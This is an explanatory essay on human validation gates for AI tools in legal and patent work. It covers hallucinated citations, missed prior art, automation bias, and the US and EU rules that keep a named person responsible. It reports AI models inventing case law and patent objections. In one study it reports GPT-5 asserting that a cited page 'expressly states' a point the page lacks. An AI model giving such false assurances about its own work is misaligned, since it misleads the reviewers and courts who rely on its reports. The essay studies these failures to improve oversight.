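# Human review checkpoints for AI tools in legal and patent work

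## What a validation gate is and what it is meant to catch

Lawyers, patent attorneys, patent examiners and judges use AI tools to find case law, draft briefs, search for earlier inventions and sort evidence. A validation gate is a step in this work where a qualified person must check an AI output and accept, change or reject it before anything goes to the court, the client or the patent office. The output may be a whole brief, a single citation or a yes-or-no answer. Whoever releases the output is responsible for it.

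The following two examples are invented. In the first, an employee sues over her dismissal, and the employer argues that she sued too late. Her lawyer asks an AI tool for decisions in which courts extended the deadline. Within a minute, the tool produces three pages of argument citing five decisions, each with a volume and page number and a sentence on what the court held.

In the second, a small company has designed a bicycle lamp that dims itself when another rider approaches. Its patent attorney gives the description to an AI search tool and asks whether the lamp is new. The tool returns a report with a table comparing the lamp to eight earlier patents. None of the patents has every feature of the lamp, and the report's conclusion is that the lamp is new.

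Both documents look finished. Both contain serious mistakes, and it takes different work to find each one.

### The tools and the patent terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the likely next word. It writes by repeating that prediction, so a citation it produces looks like a real one whether or not the case exists. An invented case, quotation, fact or legal proposition that a model presents as real is called a hallucination.

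Legal research products commonly add retrieval, which means the software searches a database of real decisions and statutes and the model writes its answer from the passages found. This reduces invented cases but does not eliminate errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in such tools. The tools tested are older than those now on sale, but the search can still miss the relevant document, and the model can still misstate a document it was given. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) treats such misstatements as especially worrying in legal work because a small distortion of a holding can change the analysis.

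A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Its claims determine what the right covers. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) explains that each claim is a single sentence that defines the invention as a combination of features. A claim for the bicycle lamp might have three features: a lamp, a sensor that detects an oncoming rider, and a controller that lowers the beam when the sensor detects one.

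Prior art is what was public before the application. It includes anything made available in writing, by word of mouth, through use or in any other non-confidential way, according to Hindles' *The European patent application procedure*, a guide by a firm of patent attorneys. A claim is novel over an earlier document if that document does not disclose at least one of the claim's features. The claim must also involve an inventive step, which under the European rule set out in the European Patent Office's *Case Law of the Boards of Appeal* means that the invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the field who knows the prior art. So an old patent that shows the lamp and the sensor, but no controller, leaves the claim novel. It may still help to defeat the claim if any lighting engineer would have thought to add the controller.

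### In, on and over the loop

People often describe human control of a machine by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". These terms have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that they also appear in US nuclear policy, which bars agencies from using AI meant to remove the human in the loop from decisions on nuclear use. Writers use the terms inconsistently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to distinguish them by whether the system would produce the output without the person.

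In their account, a person in the loop works as a gate because nothing comes out unless she acts. A person on the loop is more like a switch, because the process runs by itself but she can stop or redirect it. If the software sends the lamp report to the client only when the attorney releases it, she is in the loop. If the report goes out at five o'clock unless she objects, she is on the loop. She may read it with equal care under both arrangements, but if she is ill that day, the report stays in the office under the first and goes to the client under the second.

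A person over the loop reviews the tool's performance across many outputs, perhaps a sample of last quarter's search reports, rather than deciding on each one. She then changes the tool's settings or the uses that the firm permits. This role has no settled name. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, uses "after-the-loop" for review once an operation is over, while Baum and Laux classify periodic review of logs as a delayed form of being on the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human-in-command" for the related idea of people who keep ultimate authority over a system. A validation gate needs someone in the loop, because a review in April is too late to stop a brief that the firm filed in February. A firm can still sensibly have people in all three positions.

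### Oracle use

A validation gate requires the person in the loop to check the AI output. Baum and Laux use "gate" more broadly, for any mandatory sign-off, however routine it has become. A validation gate is meant to prevent oracle use, the habit of treating an AI output as a final answer without examining its grounds. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly argue that reviewers need enough independence to challenge AI outputs, and should not defer to them as "infallible experts".

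In a Georgia murder case, unchecked AI output ended up in a judge's order. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, asked for a new trial. Assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie used AI software to draft the state's briefs against her and a proposed order for the judge, and did not independently verify the citations. In *Payne v. State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia identified nine citations in the judge's order that either did not exist or did not support the point. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) adds that the judge had signed the order as drafted, and that Payne's own lawyer told the justices he had not noticed the false case law either.

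The prosecutor and the judge were both in the loop in the causal sense, since the brief needed her to file it and the order needed his or her signature to take effect. Neither step stopped the errors. (Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, automation bias, but a reviewer can also simply be in a hurry.)

### Four kinds of error

Different kinds of error require different checks. A reviewer can catch an invented source by looking it up and a misdescribed source by reading it. Finding a missing source requires a new search, and recognising a wrong judgement based on correct materials requires expertise.

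**Invented source.** Suppose the third case in the employee's brief does not exist. A clerk with no knowledge of employment law can discover this by typing the volume and page number into a database. The clerk also has to compare the case name, because an invented case can carry the volume and page number of a real one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* CourtListener, a free repository of US opinions, returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the paper's test set, so a blank result there calls for a further search but doesn't prove that the case was invented.

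**Misdescribed source.** The second case in the brief is real, but the brief misdescribes it, because the court refused to extend the deadline. Looking up the citation confirms only that the case exists, so a reviewer has to read the decision to notice the error. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, contrasts this error with inventing a source. An agent that cites Article 1300 of a civil code with 1,260 articles has invented a source, while one that cites Article 1062 as the rule on a married couple's joint debts has misdescribed a real article, which governs their joint property.

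Reading cited cases is slow, and the number to read is growing. When Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, the newer models cited more cases per document than the older ones, and the cases they cited were less famous. An experienced lawyer may know from memory what a landmark case decided but is unlikely to know an obscure one.

**Missing source.** Suppose that a 2009 Japanese application for a motorcycle headlamp has all three features of the bicycle lamp but describes them as "glare suppression control", and the AI report omits it. The attorney can read all eight patents in the table and find no mistake, because the table has no entry for the missing application. To find it, she has to search again, with other words or in another collection.

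Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel or Not?*, measured this problem on 1,000 US patent applications. They gave AI agents a collection of about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers that included every document the human examiners had cited. The agents could search for titles and abstracts, open promising documents, and choose which to rely on in a written decision. Of the references the examiners cited, the best agent found an average of 48.7%, opened 35.6% and relied on 32.4%. Yet its final decision agreed with the examiner's 87% of the time.

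*Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, 2026) argues that scores in this field often reflect how the benchmark was built. The recall figures here may understate how well the agents search, because this benchmark gives no credit for finding a different document that is just as damaging to the claim. The gap between those figures and the 87% is still a warning against judging a search tool by its verdicts, since a firm could see the tool repeatedly agree with examiners and never learn how much of the evidence it had missed.

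**Wrong judgement** means that the conclusion is wrong even though the sources are real, complete and correctly described. The remaining cases in the employee's brief did extend the deadline, but for people who were in hospital, whereas she had left two letters unopened. Someone who knows how judges in that area reason would have to assess whether a court would treat her the same way. In the lamp report, the question might be whether an old patent for a lamp that "adapts to its surroundings" discloses a sensor for oncoming riders, which a second search will not answer.

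Models both invent objections and miss valid ones on such questions. In *PatRe* (2026), a benchmark in which models write examiners' decisions, they often rejected applications that deserved a grant, citing made-up conflicts with prior art. On novelty, the rate of invented objections was 47.5% and the rate of missed objections was 40.3%. These rates will become outdated, since the models tested include older ones such as LLaMA-3.3-70B.

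Real errors can belong to more than one of these kinds. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) call invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". They imagine a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. A tool answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the appellate rules. The rule exists and sets a 30-day limit, but the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reviewer who looks up and reads the cited text will pass the answer. To catch the error, she must look for a provision that the answer left out, and she will do that only if she already suspects that suing the government changes the deadline.

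### Why good prose is a poor guide

A reviewer can detect an invented citation because its number doesn't lead to a real source, but the other three kinds of error leave no such sign in the text. A junior lawyer who doesn't understand a case often writes a muddled paragraph about it, which alerts the partner. A model's paragraph can read just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right.

*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of professional patent tasks from the software firm PatSnap, scored form and substance separately, using an AI judge and scoring guides reviewed by patent experts. In one software set-up, all seven models scored 100 out of 100 for the form of the specification, the part of a patent application that describes the invention. The same models scored between 40.8 and 52.5 for whether their narrower "dependent" claims added useful fallback protection.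 In replies to examiners' objections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 85.8 for completeness and compliance, but 31.6 for understanding the case and choosing a strategy. A reviewer who skims for missing sections and odd phrasing would be checking what these systems already do well.

Court records can mislead in a similar way, because they include only the errors that courts noticed. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But that ranking leaves out helpful precedents that neither side found, since lawyers aren't sanctioned for missing them. Even the best-known incident, the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, involved more than one type of error. The lawyers filed material that ChatGPT had invented, and Charlotin's database of court decisions,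 *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

### What an escaped error costs

An escaped error is a wrong AI output that passes the gate. In litigation, it can quickly cause harm. The Georgia court threw out the order against Payne, who is serving life in prison, and the trial court must now decide again whether she gets a new trial. In other cases in Charlotin's database, an Iowa appeals court treated a litigant's arguments as waived because they cited no valid authority, and a Québec court annulled an arbitration award that rested on non-existent sources. In Alabama, a lawyer's five fabricated cases and three false quotations led to a costs order of $17,200. The database held 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor.

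An opponent and a judge usually read a brief within weeks or months, though both can miss errors, as they did in Georgia. It may be years before anyone tries to find fault with a patent search report. By then, the company may have obtained its patent, built a factory and sold licences. Then a competitor who wants to make the same lamp pays for an invalidity search, which looks for prior art that can defeat a granted patent, and finds the headlamp from 2009.

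Some prior art is still unpublished on the day of the search, so no tool can find it. In Europe, as Hindles explain, an application that someone else filed earlier counts against novelty even if the patent office publishes it only later. The report can therefore accurately state only that a search of certain databases on a certain date found nothing. If the attorney lets "the invention is new" go to the client instead, an error has passed the gate, even if the search was perfect.

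## Why responsibility stays with a named person

If the lamp report is wrong, the client will hold the patent attorney who sent it responsible, and so will a court or a disciplinary board. US courts and the US patent office mostly apply rules older than generative AI, under which whoever signs a document vouches for it, whatever produced the first draft. The European Union has gone further and put duties on the people who build and use AI systems, though the most relevant ones do not apply until the end of 2027.

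### The signature in US federal courts

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers filed in federal civil cases. At least one lawyer must sign each paper in her own name, or the party must if he has no lawyer. By signing, filing, submitting or later arguing from a paper, she certifies four things, each after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
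- Its legal contentions have support in existing law, or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
- Its factual contentions have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of fact rest on the evidence, or on a reasonable lack of information.

In the dismissal case, the employee's lawyer certifies that there is legal support for extending the deadline. Neither the invented decision nor the real one, in which the court refused to extend it, gives her that support. But she doesn't guarantee that the argument will win or that every sentence is correct. If she reads the decisions, searches again and still misses an unfavorable precedent, she has probably made a reasonable inquiry. Filing the three pages unread is not a reasonable inquiry, and some federal courts have held that filing without inquiry breaks the rule even if the claim is sound.

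In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges could sanction the person who signed a court filing under Rule 11, but not the signer's firm, because the rule was meant to impress on signers their "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Since a 1993 amendment, courts must hold the firm jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances, but the signer remains responsible.

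### Competence and supervision

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adapt into binding rules. In July 2024 its ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is not binding. The committee wrote that lawyers need not be experts in the technology, but they need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

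In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts herself and finding the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily need to read all the others. The committee was stricter about court filings. Before submitting AI-drafted material, a lawyer should review its analysis and citations and correct any errors, including invented sources and a failure to mention controlling authority. She also may not rely on a tool alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim, because both require her own judgement.

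Opinion 512 also requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI use, and its supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff meet their professional duties when they use it. The model rules already took a similar approach to paralegals and outside contractors, allowing a lawyer to delegate work but not responsibility for it. The comparison between AI and paralegals is limited because paralegals know when they have made up a case.

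### The patent office's version

Anyone who presents a paper to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), including an inventor without an attorney, makes a certification under a federal regulation, 37 CFR 11.18. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) explains that the regulation has the same substantive requirements as the certification in Rule 11.

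In 2024 the office issued two notices on the use of AI in papers submitted to it. In February its director, Kathi Vidal, wrote to its two tribunals in *The Applicability of Existing Regulations as to Party and Practitioner Misconduct* (Vidal, 2024), "Simply assuming the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry." An inquiry might include finding out how someone prepared the paper and whether that method could have introduced errors or omissions. The April notice, which prevails if the two conflict, was addressed to everyone who deals with the office and repeated the point with "relying on" in place of "assuming".

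In the April notice, the USPTO also worked out what a personal signature means when software can fill in forms and upload them:

- A person must insert her own signature. A secretary can't type it for her, even on her instructions, and neither can an AI tool.
- An AI system cannot hold a USPTO account, and an attorney cannot register one as a member of her support staff.
- Inventors, attorneys and others closely involved in an application must disclose what they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. They cannot transfer this duty to a tool.
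- Whoever signs a list of prior art for the examiner must have reviewed each document on it, and should remove those that are clearly irrelevant.

The rule on reference lists matters because a search tool can produce hundreds of references with almost no effort, and an attorney might think it safest to send them all. The examiner would then have to find the 2009 headlamp reference among them. The patent office imposed no general duty to disclose that AI helped with a paper, although some judges require a certificate about AI in court filings.

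Unlike the regulation, the notice does not have the force of law. Parts of the notice are also out of date because they rely on 2024 inventorship guidance, which the office rescinded in November 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). The rest still appears to apply, since a February 2026 update to Werner's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Issues Guidance on AI* (2024) describes the April guidance for practitioners as still in effect.

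The office has since disciplined a patent attorney over AI-invented citations. In August 2026 it posted a public reprimand of the attorney, a Californian who had given a court a chart citing passages that did not exist in the record of the patent in dispute (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). According to *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026), he had used a second AI tool to review the first tool's draft, but the errors still reached the court.

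### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it in its work. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which appear in Annex III. These include systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The Act's introductory recitals state that the final decision must remain a human one, and they exclude purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk category.

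A judge in Lyon who asks her court's research tool about an employment deadline would therefore normally be using a high-risk system, but a lawyer who asks her firm's own tool the same question would not, at least under this entry in Annex III. The annex does not mention patent examination.

Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

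Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it places the duty on the right party. It mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls each reviewer's caseload, training and fatigue. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include awareness of automation bias, as far as deployers control its causes, but that is their interpretation and not the Act's wording.

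Awareness may not be enough. A judge can complete a training course on automation bias and still sign summaries without reading them. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the article as requiring measures that work. Proving a breach would be hard, since one bad decision rarely shows that the reviewer was biased. They suggest that experts could examine the conditions of review, including time stamps that show how quickly the reviewer approved each output.

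None of this binds a court yet. An EU regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the duties for Annex III systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

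In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left with a bank that couldn't explain the score and an agency that said it had decided nothing.

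Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a final decision counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if it rested decisively on an automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make an automated decision.

Suppose a legal aid office scores applicants on their chances of winning, and a caseworker turns away nearly everyone who scores below 40, signing each refusal. Under *SCHUFA*, the score would probably still count as the decision. Rule 11 differs in that a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it, whether or not she thought about it. Article 22 also has a narrower reach. It protects individuals against decisions about them, so it doesn't cover a report on whether a company's lamp is new.

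### The argument against delegation

These rules determine who is responsible now, but a legislature could change them. The case for keeping a person responsible goes roughly like this:

1. A decision that binds other people must come with reasons.
2. Those people must be able to challenge it.
3. If the decision-maker acted improperly, there must be someone to punish or to make pay.
4. A model can write the reasons. It cannot answer for them under challenge, lose a licence or pay damages.
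5. So a person who can do these things must adopt the output before it binds anyone.

The argument applies most directly to judges and patent examiners. Briefs and search reports are not binding, but courts and clients act on them, sometimes without checking. In the Georgia murder case, the judge adopted the prosecutor's draft as the court's order.

The law doesn't always require reasons for a decision. Juries announce verdicts without explanation, and the US Supreme Court uses a single line to turn down most of the cases brought to it. It is more defensible to say that a losing party needs reasons when she has a right to attack them on appeal. A model can write such reasons, often fluently, so the text itself is weak evidence that anyone weighed the case. The reasons in the Georgia order included false citations. A judge adds something by adopting reasons, because she accepts that they justify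 the result and can expect lawyers to quote them to her in the next case.

The right to challenge a decision requires a competent person to hear the objection, but it doesn't obviously require one to make the original decision. A driver, for example, can contest a speeding fine issued by a camera and a computer. This weakens the argument that the right to challenge requires human review from the start. The usual answer is that challenges take money and knowledge, so most wrong decisions would stand if the only human check came on appeal. A lamp company, for instance, has no reason to challenge its patent search report until a competitor produces an earlier Japanese headlamp that the search missed.

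A further answer applies to judges. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that no standard outside legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision was correct, and only another legal procedure can assess it. If so, a court can't excuse skipping the human judge by showing that the software reached the right answer, because whether the answer is right depends partly on how the court reached it. This argument is much weaker for a prior art search, because the headlamp application existed in 2009 whether or not anyone followed a procedure to find it.

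**Sanction and compensation.** The premise that a responsible person can be sanctioned and made to compensate others works well for lawyers, whom a court can fine, a bar authority can suspend and a client can sue. It works badly for judges and patent examiners, because US judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts and an examiner doesn't compensate a company whose patent later proves invalid. Both answer for their work in other ways, such as appeal, internal review and, in serious cases, discipline.

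Companies as well as people can be made to pay fines and damages, and a legislature could in theory make an AI system a legal person and require it to carry insurance. A victim could then collect, because compensation requires only a party with money. But deterrence requires someone who could have checked the output and had reason to fear the consequences of not checking. A fine paid on a model's behalf may persuade its owner to retrain it, but the model has no professional licence to lose if the next brief it drafts contains errors.

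The argument still supports a narrower conclusion than step 5, that someone with the power to stop an output and something to lose if it is wrong should take responsibility for it. A judge's reputation and reversal record are more likely to be at stake than her savings. The argument doesn't show that she must repeat all the work herself.

### Blame without power

In practice, the person who signs may have little power to stop anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the problem in a 2019 article on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in automated systems the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

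One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame went to them, although automation had left them with few chances to practise flying by hand at that height.

A law firm could put a junior lawyer in the same position by giving her 300 AI-generated document summaries to approve by six o'clock and keeping a record of her approvals. If a summary is wrong, the firm can use the record to show that she approved it. The firm has an incentive to work this way, because a reviewer with too little time to catch errors costs less than one with enough time and can still be blamed. Rules can add to the pressure. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how far an overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter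 under the Act once harm occurs and someone questions compliance. Longer instructions will make it easier to find one that she missed.

The best reply is that the law already gives responsibilities to others besides the reviewer. Rule 11 makes firms jointly responsible, Opinion 512 puts duties on managers, and Article 26 will require deployers to give overseers authority and support. The time stamps that Laux and Ruschemeier propose to examine could also protect the junior lawyer by showing that the firm gave her about a minute for each summary.

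This answer is only partial, because a managing partner can point to a written policy, and a client who has lost a case may never see the time stamps. The objection, though, is really to making people responsible without giving them time or authority. That is a reason to hold the firm accountable for the conditions of review, but little reason to remove the reviewer's name.

### Oversight as an excuse for bad tools

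In a 2022 article, Ben Green objected to the requirement of human oversight itself. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people could not provide the oversight the policies required. Second, because the policies were based on the assumption that people could, officials could use them to justify adopting tools that were faulty or that the public had good reason to oppose. For example, a court that would not let software decide bail alone might buy it if the contract promised that a judge would make the final decision.

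Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often assume a person and a machine together will combine the strengths of both, when they may combine the weaknesses. A person can be included for purposes such as correcting errors, explaining a result, treating someone with dignity, slowing things down or taking responsibility, and someone included for one purpose may be useless for another. For example, a court clerk may be good at explaining a decision to a distressed litigant without having checked the software's reading of the statute.

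The AI Act illustrates the risk, because a promise of human review can help exempt a system from the duties meant to make that review work. Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt from the Act's main duties if their provider judges that they pose no significant risk. One ground for exemption is that the system does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that even a supporting tool can lead people to over-rely on it, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale.

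Green's alternative still provides for accountability. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead. A court could follow this process and still require the judge to sign.

The objection has much more force against a law that permits a risky use on condition that a person oversees it than against Rule 11 and the USPTO's regulation. Neither of these approves any tool, and vendors can't cite them as proof that a product is safe. Both leave the lawyer to decide whether a tool is worth using and to face the consequences if it isn't.

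### When the machine is more accurate

Review can also make the results worse. Suppose that a tool is wrong in a share *e* of its outputs. A reviewer's catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that she detects, and we can assume that she corrects each of them properly. But she also changes some right outputs into wrong ones, at a rate *f*. After review, the share of wrong outputs is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

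The first part is the errors she missed, and the second is the errors she added. Review reduces the total only if *f* is smaller than *de*/(1 − *e*).

A hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, catching half the errors but with a 3% chance of spoiling each right answer. If the tool makes 200 errors, she removes 100 and adds 24, leaving 124. If a better tool makes only 20 errors, she removes 10 and adds about 29, leaving 39. Her review greatly reduces the first tool's errors but nearly doubles the second's. To reduce errors with the better tool, she would have to spoil less than about 1% of right answers.

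The AI Act's wording does little to guard against this. It mentions the tendency to trust machines too much but not the tendency to trust them too little. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this choice could reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to occasional human error. They add that the omission may encourage providers to design systems that nudge people towards rejecting good outputs. Some of the harm would fall on the deployer and on people whose rights depend on the decision.

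The calculation needs a right answer to count against, which exists for "does this case exist?" but is much harder to define for "should the court extend the deadline?" A score for the second question usually measures agreement with earlier decisions or with a panel of lawyers, and a court can have good reasons to depart from both. The rate *f* also depends on how the gate works. A reviewer will spoil few good citations if she can strike one out only after attaching the database result that shows it is wrong, but she may spoil many good conclusions if she can rewrite them because they feel off.

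A low error rate is a reason to check less, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the remaining errors. If her firm has tested the tool, a partner could sign a summary she hasn't checked line by line and accept responsibility for the risk. Opinion 512's contract example allows something close to this for work inside a firm. The USPTO does not allow it for papers filed there, because the person presenting a paper must review it, however reliable the tool has been.

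Requiring a named person to take responsibility is easy to defend while AI tools still invent citations and miss prior art. If the tools become much more reliable than their reviewers, the requirement will need a different defence, probably one based on fairness to the people affected. It will then be harder to justify for a routine search than for a judgment.

### Could vendors or institutions carry the liability?

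A vendor is in some ways better placed than a lawyer to bear liability for an AI tool's errors. It can measure errors across thousands of users, fix a fault for all of them, and spread the cost of mistakes through its prices or insurance. The lawyer sees only her own cases and usually can't inspect the model. If the aim is to prevent errors at the lowest cost, there is a good argument for making the vendor pay for at least part of the losses.

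Existing law often doesn't hold AI vendors liable for errors in legal work. Vendors can limit their liability by contract. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a failed lawsuit or a worthless patent. Legislatures could go further, and shared liability would also reduce the risk that a junior reviewer takes all the blame. The 1993 change to Rule 11 is a precedent for holding an institution responsible while keeping the individual responsible too.

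Shifting all responsibility from the lawyer to the vendor would be a mistake. If the vendor paid for every error that got through, the lawyer would have less reason to look for errors, and a later payment would do little for someone like Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence while the courts sort out a false order. The vendor also can't see much of what makes an output wrong. Its tool may describe all five deadline cases perfectly and still give bad advice because its input left out the two unopened letters.

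## How a gate is built, from trigger to signature

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and task needed. A gate has to be more specific. It needs a trigger, automatic checks, evidence for the reviewer, a suitable reviewer, a set of choices, a block on release and a log.

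### The trigger

The trigger is the event that starts a review. It takes a draft, its type and its destination as input, then creates a task for a named reviewer and puts the draft on hold.

The worst failure is a trigger that never goes off. A firm might put the trigger in its AI drafting tool, so that every brief written there goes to review. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot on her phone about employment deadlines and pastes the answer into her brief has bypassed it. A trigger at the point of filing is harder to bypass because every brief has to pass that point. It also stops briefs that contain no AI text, but this adds little work because the signer has to check those too.

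It is risky to rely on the tool to request human help. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that a system will do so among common false assumptions about oversight in its guide *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may continue unless its designers gave it a way to stop and hand the case to a person.

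### Automatic pre-checks

Before a person reviews the draft, software can list which of its citations and quotations it could match to a source. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, for example, finds every citation in a block of text and looks each one up among about 18 million in CourtListener. A tool like this could find the invented case in the employee's brief within seconds.

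A citation pre-check will also raise false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test of a checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker caught the reviewer's made-up cases, but it gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a citation from Westlaw, a subscription database. It rejected other real cases because the brief had abbreviated their names. Liu and colleagues found that, among correct citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A pre-check should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist".

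Checking whether a real page supports the sentence that cites it is much harder. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in real court opinions and briefs and asked 14 configurations of AI models to judge them. The models detected 93 to 100% of the citations changed to a case from an unrelated document. For citations changed to the wrong page of the right case, they detected only 37 to 61% in opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs.

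One of these citations supported a quotation about reading statements in context, but the altered page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation anyway and attributed to the page a sentence that was not there. In about two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined, the model gave a similar assurance that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" the point. A lawyer who reads that assurance instead of the page may be worse off than with no pre-check.

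An ordinary text search would have caught many of these mistakes. When GPT-5 wrongly approved a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. A strict search can also flag correct quotations, however, because of ellipses, square brackets or badly scanned pages. With stricter instructions, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions, but they also flagged more of the good citations.

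Giving a model search tools leads to a similar trade-off. In tests by Liu and colleagues on brief excerpts with planted errors, GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but about three in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 62.8% with far fewer false alarms. Newer models may well do better, but part of the difficulty is that the page numbers of many decisions are available only in paid databases.

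### The evidence on the reviewer's screen

The reviewer needs to see the AI output next to the passages it is based on. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a project on scoring AI answers about contracts, researchers asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. One compares each sentence of the answer with the matching part of the contract. Another checks whether the answer addresses the question, then clicks through the citations, then looks elsewhere in the contract for anything the answer missed.

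A screen that shows only the passages the AI chose makes that last step harder. In the lamp report, the attorney would see no sign of the Japanese headlamp. If the screen also listed the databases and search terms, she might notice that the tool never searched for "glare suppression".

Evidence that is slow to check can cancel out the time an AI tool saves. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who work on transactions, compliance and other matters outside court. The lawyers said that tracing AI statements back to official texts could take longer than verifying by hand. One wanted every statement about a company's shareholders to come with a dated screenshot of the official register or a link to it. Most of the lawyers had three years' experience or less, so senior lawyers may have other priorities.

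### The reviewer

The TechDispatch takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a technical means of overriding the system, the information to judge its output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Software can supply the first two, but the others depend largely on the employer.

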